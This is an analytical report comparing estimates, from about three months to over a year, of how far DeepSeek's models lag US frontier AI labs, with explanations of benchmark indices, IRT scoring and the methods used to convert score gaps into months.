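# Estimates of how far DeepSeek lags behind US frontier AI labs

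## What it means to be months behind

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models and publishes their weights, the trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run them. The best American labs don't release the weights of their strongest models. Since DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, evaluators, government bodies and lab leaders have estimated how many months the company is behind the frontier, meaning the best capability that any publicly released model has reached at a given date. Their estimates range from about three months to well over a year. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about how good the models are, but much of it comes from differences in what they compare and how they convert test scores into months.

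### The models and their dates

A lag applies to a particular model on a particular day. The dates below come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026). The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as of 1 September 2026. The research group Epoch AI produces this index by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. A dash marks a missing score.

| DeepSeek release | Date | ECI | Best model from another Chinese lab that day |
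|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | Qwen2.5-72B (129.1) |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | – | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 145.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1) |
| V4 Pro, with the smaller V4 Flash | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 (Pro) | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) |
| V4 Flash update | 31 July 2026 | 154.4 | Kimi K3 (157.3) |
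| V4 Pro update | 13 August 2026 | 155.2 | Kimi K3 (157.3) |
| V4.1 Flash | 10 September 2026 | – | – |

DeepSeek released V4 as a preview in April and in full over the summer, so "V4 Pro" can refer to either version. The August version scores six ECI points above the April one, which is about five months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. An estimate from the spring of 2026 therefore describes a weaker model than the one DeepSeek's customers were using by the autumn.

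DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1 Flash as the smallest model in a new family and reported better results for it than for V4 Pro. It updated V4.1 Flash on 17 October. A larger V4.1 Pro was still to come, and the change log, whose latest entry is dated 13 November, does not list one.

### DeepSeek, China and open weights

Writers switch between three comparisons, often without saying so: DeepSeek against the American labs, all Chinese labs against the American labs, and open-weight models against closed ones. If the scale, date and method are the same, DeepSeek's lag is at least as long as that of Chinese models or open-weight models as a group, because the best model in each group is at least as good as DeepSeek's best.

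China's lag behind the US tends to be similar to the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while frontier American models are closed. The categories don't overlap completely, since Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a hosted service and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is open-weight. When Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models for the first five months of 2026, it found an average lag of four months. The two averages aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods and use different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

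In early 2025, DeepSeek's lag was nearly the same as China's. R1 was about ten points ahead of the best model from any other Chinese lab on its release day, and still led by about six points when Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max five days later. That changed within the year, and DeepSeek's main rival has been Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. According to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67 in November 2025 on the Intelligence Index, a composite maintained by the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 57 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The two models are only about one point apart on the ECI, so the size of Moonshot's lead depended heavily on the scale.

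V4 did not regain DeepSeek the lead among Chinese models. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gave V4 Pro a score of 52 on release day, behind Kimi K2.6 at 54. Chris McGuire nonetheless called V4 "likely the strongest Chinese model, but only narrowly" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Some evidence supports this view. V4 Pro led all open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' test of agentic office work, and its margin of error on the ECI overlaps with K2.6's. But K2.6 scored higher on both the Artificial Analysis index and the ECI. Seven months later, the highest Chinese entry on the Artificial Analysis index was still a Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, in eleventh place and 18 points behind the leader, as Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*.

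China's lag, DeepSeek's lag and the open-weight lag can change at different times, as they did in the summer of 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) compared the launch with the US government testing body's spring estimate that DeepSeek's V4 was eight months behind, and suggested that this lead might have collapsed. The launch did shrink China's lag, but DeepSeek's kept growing because DeepSeek released nothing until its V4 Flash update two weeks later. The open-weight lag did not shrink immediately either, because Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights only on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

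### From scores to months

Evaluators calculate the lag in months from benchmark scores. They first put the results of many benchmarks on a single scale, either by averaging them, as Artificial Analysis does, or by fitting a statistical model, as Epoch and the US government's testers do. They then plot the highest score that any model had reached by each date. Labs release models at intervals, so this frontier stays flat for weeks or months and then jumps. Finally, evaluators find the date when the frontier passed the trailing model's score. The lag is the time since that date.

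An invented example shows where the choices lie. Suppose the American labs have released three frontier models:

| Model | Month of release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 |
| B | 4 | 108 |
| C | 12 | 112 |

In month 12 a trailing lab releases a model that scores 106. No American model scored exactly 106. Model A, the last frontier model to score lower, came out twelve months earlier, and model B, the first to score higher, came out eight months earlier, so matching models gives a lag of eight to twelve months. An evaluator who wants one number can interpolate. Since 106 is three quarters of the way from A's score to B's, the frontier would have reached it in month 3, which gives a lag of nine months.

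The other method ignores the individual steps and uses the average pace:

lag in months = 12 × (frontier score − trailing score) ÷ points gained per year

The frontier rose from 100 to 112 points in a year. The trailing model is six points behind, which is a six-month lag at that rate.

The estimates of six months and of eight to twelve months come from the same four scores, and they differ because progress was uneven. Model B scored well above the straight line from A to C, so the frontier passed 106 early and then slowed down. If B had scored only 102, the frontier would not have reached 106 until model C, which came out the same day as the trailing lab's model. Matching to the next model above would then give a lag of zero, matching to the next model below would give eight months, and the division would still give six.

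Real estimates show the same pattern. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), used a provisional ECI score to place Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models, one from February and one from March 2026. Matching K3 to those models gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines gave 6.1 months. The analyst prefers trend lines because they treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is narrowing, but concedes that they depend on the type of curve and can hide a sudden break. This limitation matters for K3, which may have been such a break.

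The estimated lag also depends on what counts as a tie. Epoch's comparison of countries treats two models as equal if they are within one ECI point, or just under four weeks of progress at the recent pace. Its comparison of open-weight and closed models uses a more lenient rule. Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates all the scores, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag under this rule was four months. It would have been six if the open-weight model had needed a higher central score.

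The starting date is open to argument. Anthropic launched its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, but its staff had access to some version from 24 February, as scaling01 notes. Counting from internal use instead of launch would add six weeks to any lag behind that model.

### Why the lag changes after release day

A model's score doesn't change after its release, and neither does the date on which the frontier passed that score. The lag counted from that date therefore grows by one day every day until the trailing lab releases something better. Between the release of V3.2 on 1 December 2025 and V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, DeepSeek's lag grew by nearly five months, whatever it had been at the start.

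A lab's lag is therefore lowest on the day it releases a model. If a lab is four months behind on each release day and releases a model every six months, its lag grows from four months to ten before dropping back to four, for an average of seven. One evaluator could report four months and another seven, and both would be correct. Epoch averages the lag across days, whereas an evaluation of a single new model usually gives the lag at release. A country's lag also drops more often than a single company's, because a release from any of its labs can reduce it.

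All the figures so far are backward-looking: they measure the time since the frontier was at the trailing model's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the trailing lab will need to reach the present frontier, which is more interesting for many purposes but has to be forecast. In the invented example, the trailing lab has six points to make up. If it gains twelve points a year, as the frontier did, it needs six months, the same as the backward-looking lag calculated by the division method. At eight points a year it needs nine months, and at eighteen it needs four, though the backward-looking lag is the same in all three cases.

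For Kimi K3, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview launched, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. This is nearly double the backward-looking trend figure of 6.1 months, but the two numbers are not quite comparable. The projection measures the time to match the highest-scoring American model rather than a point on the American trend line, and it counts from that model's launch in April. Counted from K3's release in July, the remaining wait was under eight months.

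### Scores near the maximum

Many benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model solves. As the best models approach 100%, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one remains much more capable.

Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks through a computer's command line, shows how an easier test can understate a lead. DeepSeek reported 90.6 for V4.1 Flash on version 2.1, so no rival could have led it by more than 9.4 points. On the harder version 4.0, the same model scored 31.2, while DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites OpenAI's figure of 57.9 for GPT-6 Astra, which had come out a week earlier. That lead of almost 27 points is larger than version 2.1 could have shown. The comparison is rough, because each company tested its own model, and the software that connects a model to its tools can change results considerably. On a single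 coding benchmark, DataNorth gives scores for V4.1 Flash from 65.6 to 74.2, depending on that software.

Converting a benchmark gap into months can greatly understate the lag when scores are near the maximum. Suppose the frontier gained 20 percentage points a year on a benchmark while scores were in the middle of the range, and now stands at 95%, with the trailing model at 90%. At the old pace, the 5-point gap equals three months, but the trailing model fails twice as often. A common correction compares the odds of success, the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks, instead of the percentages. Going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 50% to 68%, and those 18 points would take about eleven months at the old pace.

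Matching models uses only the order of the scores, so in principle it avoids this distortion. But the order becomes unreliable near the top. When several models score within a point or two of each other, chance can put the trailing one level with the newest frontier model, so that the lag appears to be zero.

However, a ceiling does not explain every small gap. On the Artificial Analysis index, which runs from 0 to 100, scaling01 estimated a trend lag of 2.9 months, less than half the ECI figure, using a curve that already allows for the ceiling. After a similar correction, Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese lab, still showed faster peak progress than the American labs. The analyst suspects instead that the index leans towards short coding and agent tasks, on which Chinese labs have concentrated.

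## Estimates of three to seven months

DeepSeek estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the frontier in the technical report it published with the model on 24 April 2026. The estimate carries some weight because a company gains little by admitting that it trails, but DeepSeek also wanted to attract customers and chose its own comparisons. If the estimate is right, V4 matched the best public models of some date between late October 2025 and late January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had the highest ECI score at the start of that period. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it on 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro took the lead on 11 December.

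ECI scores support only the six-month end of DeepSeek's range. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, V4 Pro scores 149.2, with a 90% confidence interval of 147.5 to 151.2. That interval includes GPT-5 Pro's score of 150.3 but not Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. For a three-month lag, V4 Pro would have needed to match GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 155.1, which is almost six points higher than its own.

### Seven months for China, four for open weights

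Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the US frontier since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The longest gap was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese lab matched until May 2024.

The lag was also above average when the data ended in December 2025. No Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026.

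In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months and an average gap of seven ECI points. This lag is half the Chinese average, partly because American companies also publish weights. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Epoch added that the gap in October 2025 was probably smaller than it looked, because Epoch didn't yet have enough test results to score the newest open-weight models.

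Alongside its estimate of a four-month lag for the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI reported an average gap of eight points, with a confidence interval from seven to eleven. The two results seem inconsistent, because at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, eight points take about 6.9 months (8 × 12 ÷ 14). Epoch compares the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

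Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for ties. An open-weight model has to win in only 5% of Epoch's samples, so it can count as having caught up while its central score is still clearly lower, which makes the matching date earlier. Comparing central scores, which is stricter, gives six months. The remaining difference of about a month is because Epoch matches actual releases, whereas the division assumes a steady pace.

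The 5% rule is reasonable for deciding whether there is clear evidence that the closed model was better. But it tends to underestimate the lag, because it treats unclear cases as if the open-weight model had caught up. A rule with the opposite bias, requiring the open-weight model to win in 95% of the samples, would give a lag of six months or more. Six months is a better central estimate from this study than four, which is closer to a lower bound.

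Epoch gives two more reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and closed labs don't always release their most capable models. The first reason is also relevant to the longer estimates.

DeepSeek's models had little effect on the 2026 average. V4 Pro had no ECI score when Epoch did the analysis, and V3.2 was the best open-weight model only until Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January.

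### DeepSeek's lag on Epoch's scale

The table below applies Epoch's method for China to DeepSeek alone, using Epoch's September 2026 scores. It gives the lag in months on the day of release, first from matching models and then from Epoch's trend line for the frontier.

| DeepSeek release | ECI | Lag from matching models | Lag from trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
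| R1 update, May 2025 | 142.0 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | 145.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| V4 Pro, April 2026 | 149.2 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| V4 Flash update, July 2026 | 154.4 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| V4 Pro update, August 2026 | 155.2 | 6.2 | 7.9 |

By matching, every DeepSeek release in the table since September 2025 has been about six months behind the frontier. R1 was much closer. It outscored every model the American labs had released before OpenAI's o1, which came out only five weeks before R1. But Epoch's study of Chinese models, which applied the same rule to an older set of scores, never found a lag below four months. This suggests that R1's five-week lag depends heavily on how Epoch rates the models of late 2024.

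The trend line gives longer lags because it runs through the frontier models at their release dates, while the actual frontier stays flat between releases. The difference is largest for V4 Pro, at almost three months. The matching method can also be sensitive to small changes in score. GPT-5 Pro is 1.05 points ahead of V4 Pro, just too far to count as a tie. If Epoch's next rescoring narrowed that gap by a tenth of a point, V4 Pro's lag at release would drop from 6.5 months to 5.2.

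By 1 September 2026 DeepSeek's lag from matching had grown to 6.8 months. China's, which depended on Kimi K3, was 5.9.

### Artificial Analysis and its changing index

Scores from Artificial Analysis support a shorter lag. On its Intelligence Index, V4 Pro scored 52 in April 2026 and GPT-5.5, the leading model, scored 60. A year earlier, DeepSeek's best model scored 22 and the leader scored 35, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The top score rose by 25 points in those twelve months, and at that pace the current eight-point gap equals 3.8 months of progress. This is within DeepSeek's own range and close to scaling01's trend estimate of 2.9 months for Chinese models as a group.

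The same calculation on the ECI gives a very different lag of 8.1 months, based on GPT-5.5's 9.4-point lead over V4 Pro and a rate of 14 points a year. Both calculations compare the same two models in the same way, so the difference must come from which tests each index includes and how it combines them.

The average of eight points also combines very uneven results. On a hard test of coding and command-line work, the three best open-weight models, including V4 Pro, scored between 43% and 46%, while GPT-5.5 scored 61%. On research-level physics problems, they scored between 4% and 12%, against 27% for GPT-5.5. V4 Pro did especially badly on a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers, scoring −10 to GPT-5.5's +20. This is partly because V4 Pro rarely declines to answer questions it would get wrong. Artificial Analysis measured its hallucination rate at 94%. Someone who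 mainly needs reliable facts or help with hard physics would find V4 Pro further behind than the eight-point average.

By the summer V4 Pro's score had dropped to 44 because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index on 16 June. DeepSeek had not yet updated the model. The revision replaced three tests with newer versions, removed a fourth because it no longer separated the best models, and gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55, so the gap between the same two models grew from 8 points to 11. Kimi K2.6 fell further, from 54 to 43, and V4 Pro moved ahead of it.

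Artificial Analysis (2026) made a further small revision on 6 August, which raised scores slightly, and launched version 4.2 on 4 September. Version 4.3 came soon after, with a harder command-line test and a new office automation test whose tasks are private. The table compares DeepSeek's best model with the best available American model on each version that has scores for both.

| Index version | DeepSeek | American leader | Gap |
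|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | V4 Pro: 52 | GPT-5.5: 60 | 8 |
| 4.1, June 2026 | V4 Pro: 44 | Claude Opus 4.8: 56 | 12 |
| 4.1.1, August 2026 | V4 Pro update: about 53 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | about 10 |
| 4.3, autumn 2026 | V4.1 Flash: 40 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 53 | 13 |

The June row leaves out Claude Fable 5, which scored 60 but was unavailable at the time. The August gap comes from *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*, and the American scores on version 4.3 come from Artificial Analysis. V4.1 Flash's score of 40 comes from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*.

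Scores are comparable only within a row. V4.1 Flash's 40 is lower than the 52 that V4 Pro scored in April, but on version 4.3 even the improved V4 Pro from August scores only 36. The gaps in the last column aren't comparable between rows either, because a point on a harder set of tests can represent more or less progress than a point on an easier one. The increase from 8 to 13 therefore doesn't establish that DeepSeek fell further behind, and converting the later gaps into months would require knowing how fast frontier scores rose on each version.

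Artificial Analysis moved its index to version 5 on 27 October and, for the first time, built most of it on private datasets. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, none of the tests from June remains in the same form. The best Chinese model was 6 points behind the leader in April and 18 points behind in late November, but these gaps were measured on different versions of the index, so they don't show that China's lag tripled.

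Nearly matching a new American model implies a short lag only if that model was at the frontier. When DeepSeek updated V4 Flash on 31 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 50 on its index, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which was three weeks old. Luna is the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The strongest, Sol, came out on the same day as Luna and scores five points higher on the ECI.

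### Gaps in percent

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 3%, from October 2026, makes the gap look even smaller. It is based on LiveBench, a collection of tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, on which the Chinese side scored 81.1 and the American side 83.4. The difference of 2.3 points is 2.8% of the higher score. But the Chinese score is 18.9 points short of the maximum and the American score 16.6, so the Chinese shortfall is 14% larger. The choice between 3% and 14% is a matter of presentation, and the gap narrows anyway when scores are this close to the maximum.

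Neither percentage measures time. Converting the LiveBench scores into a lag would require knowing when an American model first reached 81.1, or how fast the top score was rising. A gap of 2.3 points would amount to less than three months if the top score was rising by ten points a year, but more than nine months if it was rising by three.

Stanford's figure of 2.7% has a further problem. It comes from Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. The top American model had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, and 39 points are 2.7% of 1,464. But only the difference between two ratings has a meaning on this scale. It determines how often the higher-rated model should win:

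share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

With a 39-point difference, users should prefer the American model in about 55.6% of comparisons, leaving ties aside. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave that share unchanged but shrink the percentage gap between the ratings to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise the gap to 8.4%.

The Chinese model in this comparison was ByteDance's, so the figure doesn't measure DeepSeek's lag. At most it implies that DeepSeek's best model was no closer to the top. Converting the 56% into months would require a record of how quickly the leading rating had been rising. The percentage also reflects which answers people like, and on questions that both models handle well, voters have little reason to favour the more capable one.

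## Estimates of eight months to more than a year

The best-known longer estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1's May update and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark.

The announcement did not estimate the lag in months. Its scores showed that DeepSeek had nearly caught up at answering questions but was far behind at long tasks with software tools, a pattern that appeared again in 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, CAISI measured 89.0 for V3.1 and 89.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 scored 40.0 and GPT-5 scored 73.5.

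### CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It had tested the April preview on nine benchmarks in five domains, and the model performed similarly overall to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

CAISI combined the benchmarks with item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. In the simple version that CAISI chose, each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

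chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It expressed the abilities in points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

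GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means its odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's (3^(460 ÷ 200)). On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 has odds of 12.5 to 1, or a chance of about 93%. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have about a 58% chance.

The gap looks smaller in the benchmark percentages. On eight of the nine tests, GPT-5.5's odds of success are at most about five times V4 Pro's, and on the ninth GPT-5.5 solved every task. This is partly because a benchmark average includes tasks that both models solve easily and tasks that neither can solve. The formula also gives each model a single ability for all subjects, which doesn't describe V4 Pro well because its results are so uneven.

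CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points. The frontier gained roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 a month, so 28 points is only about two weeks of progress and affects the estimated lag much less than the choice of tests does.

CAISI's estimate is longer than Epoch AI's 6.5 months partly because the two count from different models. CAISI counts from GPT-5, the American model that V4 Pro resembles, while Epoch counts from the first one that is clearly better, which was GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. Epoch's scale also puts GPT-5 and V4 Pro at about a tie, so the two evaluators roughly agree on how good V4 Pro is.

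### Three tests with half the weight

CAISI gave each domain the same weight and divided it equally among the domain's benchmarks. The table shows the resulting weights for the nine tests. In the full calculation, some of this weight may go to older benchmarks among the 16.

| Benchmark | Domain | Weight | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 20% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
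| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software | 10% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 10% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 10% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 10% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 94% | 99% |

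V4 Pro roughly matches Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on the five science and mathematics tests. Those results alone would suggest a lag of two or three months. But V4 Pro falls 14 to 17 points behind on three tests that carry half the weight: hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond), abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) and rewriting programs in another programming language (PortBench).

The mathematics tests can't separate the strongest models, because even the small GPT-5.4 mini scores at least 90% on all three.

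On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its technical report, CAISI found V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. DeepSeek estimated a longer lag of three to six months, so it seems to have discounted its own scores.

### Objections to CAISI's figure

Outsiders cannot check PortBench because CAISI keeps the tasks private. CAISI is also part of the US government, which is competing with China. When CAISI published the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates".

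CAISI replies that it committed to the suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. That rules out dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it doesn't settle whether abstract puzzles deserve twice the weight of SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. CAISI also already knew from the 2025 evaluation that Chinese models tended to do badly on cyber tasks.

A more specific weakness is that CAISI ran V4 Pro on a subset of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond, the only cyber test of the nine, and used item response theory (IRT) to estimate its results on the rest.

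There are also signs that CAISI evaluated DeepSeek fairly. It reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, although in 2025 it had found that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best.

CAISI wrote that the lead "tends" to be roughly eight months. It did not write that the gap was widening, though some press reports cited its evaluation as evidence of this. The 2025 announcement has no figure in months for comparison.

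### Public and held-out tests

CAISI's critics and defenders disagree mainly about held-out benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on. If DeepSeek's models do worse on these, their scores on public benchmarks may reflect preparation for the tests as well as ability. CAISI's nine benchmarks can't settle this, because V4 Pro does badly on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which are held out, but also on CTF-Archive, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes as public.

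*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study, found open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. An analysis of Chinese open-weight models alone gave nearly the same results from July 2024 onwards.

The study divides each benchmark into thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measures the time between the first closed model to cross it and the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

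This method tends to give longer lags than comparing a new model with the frontier at its release. When an open-weight model crosses several thresholds at once, some of the gaps it closes are old, and the study counts those too. One data point for Kimi K2.5 is about ten months, although the model was closer to the frontier than that. The 8 to 10 months are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch's 6.5. But the study uses the same method for public and private tests, so the difference between their results needs another explanation.

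Training on public questions is one possible explanation for the difference between the public and private gaps, and the study lists others. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect private questions, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, which supplies two of the eight private benchmarks. Questions from the ARC tests, which supply another two, are sent to commercial services during testing. These three factors could make the private gap look too long. Several of the public benchmarks rely on scores that developers reported themselves.

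The private tests also cover different skills. All three benchmarks in the study's reasoning category, which has the longest lag, are private, so a model with weak reasoning would do worse on the private tests even if nobody had trained on any test. The study gives good reason to expect a longer lag on private tests, but four months is an uncertain estimate of the effect of training on public questions.

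V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, but scores on that test had been rising very quickly, so the gap may not mean a long lag. In a discussion below the study, a commenter asked how V4 Pro would fare if its 46% on the test counted. Closed models had crossed the highest relevant threshold only in November 2025, five months before V4 Pro came out. Lower thresholds would give a lag of eight or nine months. One of the study's authors agreed but warned that CAISI's test conditions differ from the official ones.

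### METR's tests on long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can handle. It records how long human experts take on each task, most of which involve software. It then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon.

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed R1 at roughly the frontier of September 2024, four months before its release. In June 2025 METR tested R1's May update and estimated its time horizon at 31 minutes. Among the frontier models in the same data, that falls between the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29 minutes) and OpenAI's o1 (39 minutes). Counting from their releases gives a lag of 5.7 to 7.2 months. Matching on the ECI gives only 1.9 months for the same update.

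METR's data thus support a longer lag than Epoch's for DeepSeek's early reasoning models, though the measurement is rough. The 95% interval for the updated R1 runs from 13 to 64 minutes, which covers the estimates for every frontier model from June 2024 to February 2025. METR also spent only about one working day per model trying to get good performance, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

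By then the frontier was well beyond the update's level. OpenAI's o3, released six weeks before the update, had a time horizon of 92 minutes.

There is no such result for V4. The update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs to May 2026, but its last DeepSeek entry is from June 2025. Testing an open-weight model takes extra work because METR needs a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps none of METR's private tasks. The log has a November 2025 entry for Kimi K2 Thinking, then the strongest Chinese model. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* gives Kimi K2 Thinking's time horizon as 58 minutes, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older.

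### Newer government tests

As of early December 2026, the V4 Pro evaluation was still the latest of a DeepSeek model in NIST's list of news from CAISI, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The eight-month estimate therefore doesn't cover the finished V4 Pro. Surge AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro reaches 59.7 on the Tuesday Work Index* gives the finished model a score of 59.7, the preview 49.1 and the leading American models about 67.

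CAISI's next overall evaluation of a Chinese model found a shorter lag of about six months. It rated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, as similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. But GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests CAISI reports for both. On the eighth, CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%.

The two models have very similar scores, yet oddly they match American models released four months apart. CAISI changed its test suite between the two evaluations, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. V4 Pro has no ExploitBench score. This change may well explain much of the difference, which would make the eight-month estimate less certain than CAISI's narrow margin of error suggests.

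Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a shorter lag, in cyber, where CAISI's results for V4 Pro were weakest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. But the 17-benchmark study found that the open-weight lag had grown since R1, so the trend seems to depend on the skill being tested.

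Later tests of Chinese models do not estimate the lag in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 also did not run its own code on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

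### Liang Wenfeng's estimate

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly gave investors a longer estimate at a meeting in May 2026, and an account of the meeting leaked. Most reports say that Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind, with about a twentieth of the computing power for training, running and researching models. Others give the lag as two years, or as 6 to 18 months. Speech-recognition software produced the Chinese transcript, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. A single misheard number could change the estimate, so even the figure of 12 to 18 months is uncertain.

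Measured backward, a lag of 12 to 18 months would put V4 Pro level with the US frontier at some point between November 2024 and May 2025, which would be hard to reconcile with the tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at the end of that period, and V4 Pro beats it on all four benchmarks that CAISI ran on both models, including SWE-Bench Verified (74% to 67%) and GPQA-Diamond (90% to 79%). CAISI's test conditions may have changed between the two evaluations, and all four benchmarks are public, but V4 Pro's overall match with GPT-5 also points to a later date. A two-year lag would put V4 Pro level with the frontier of May 2024, which DeepSeek's earlier R1 model had already passed.

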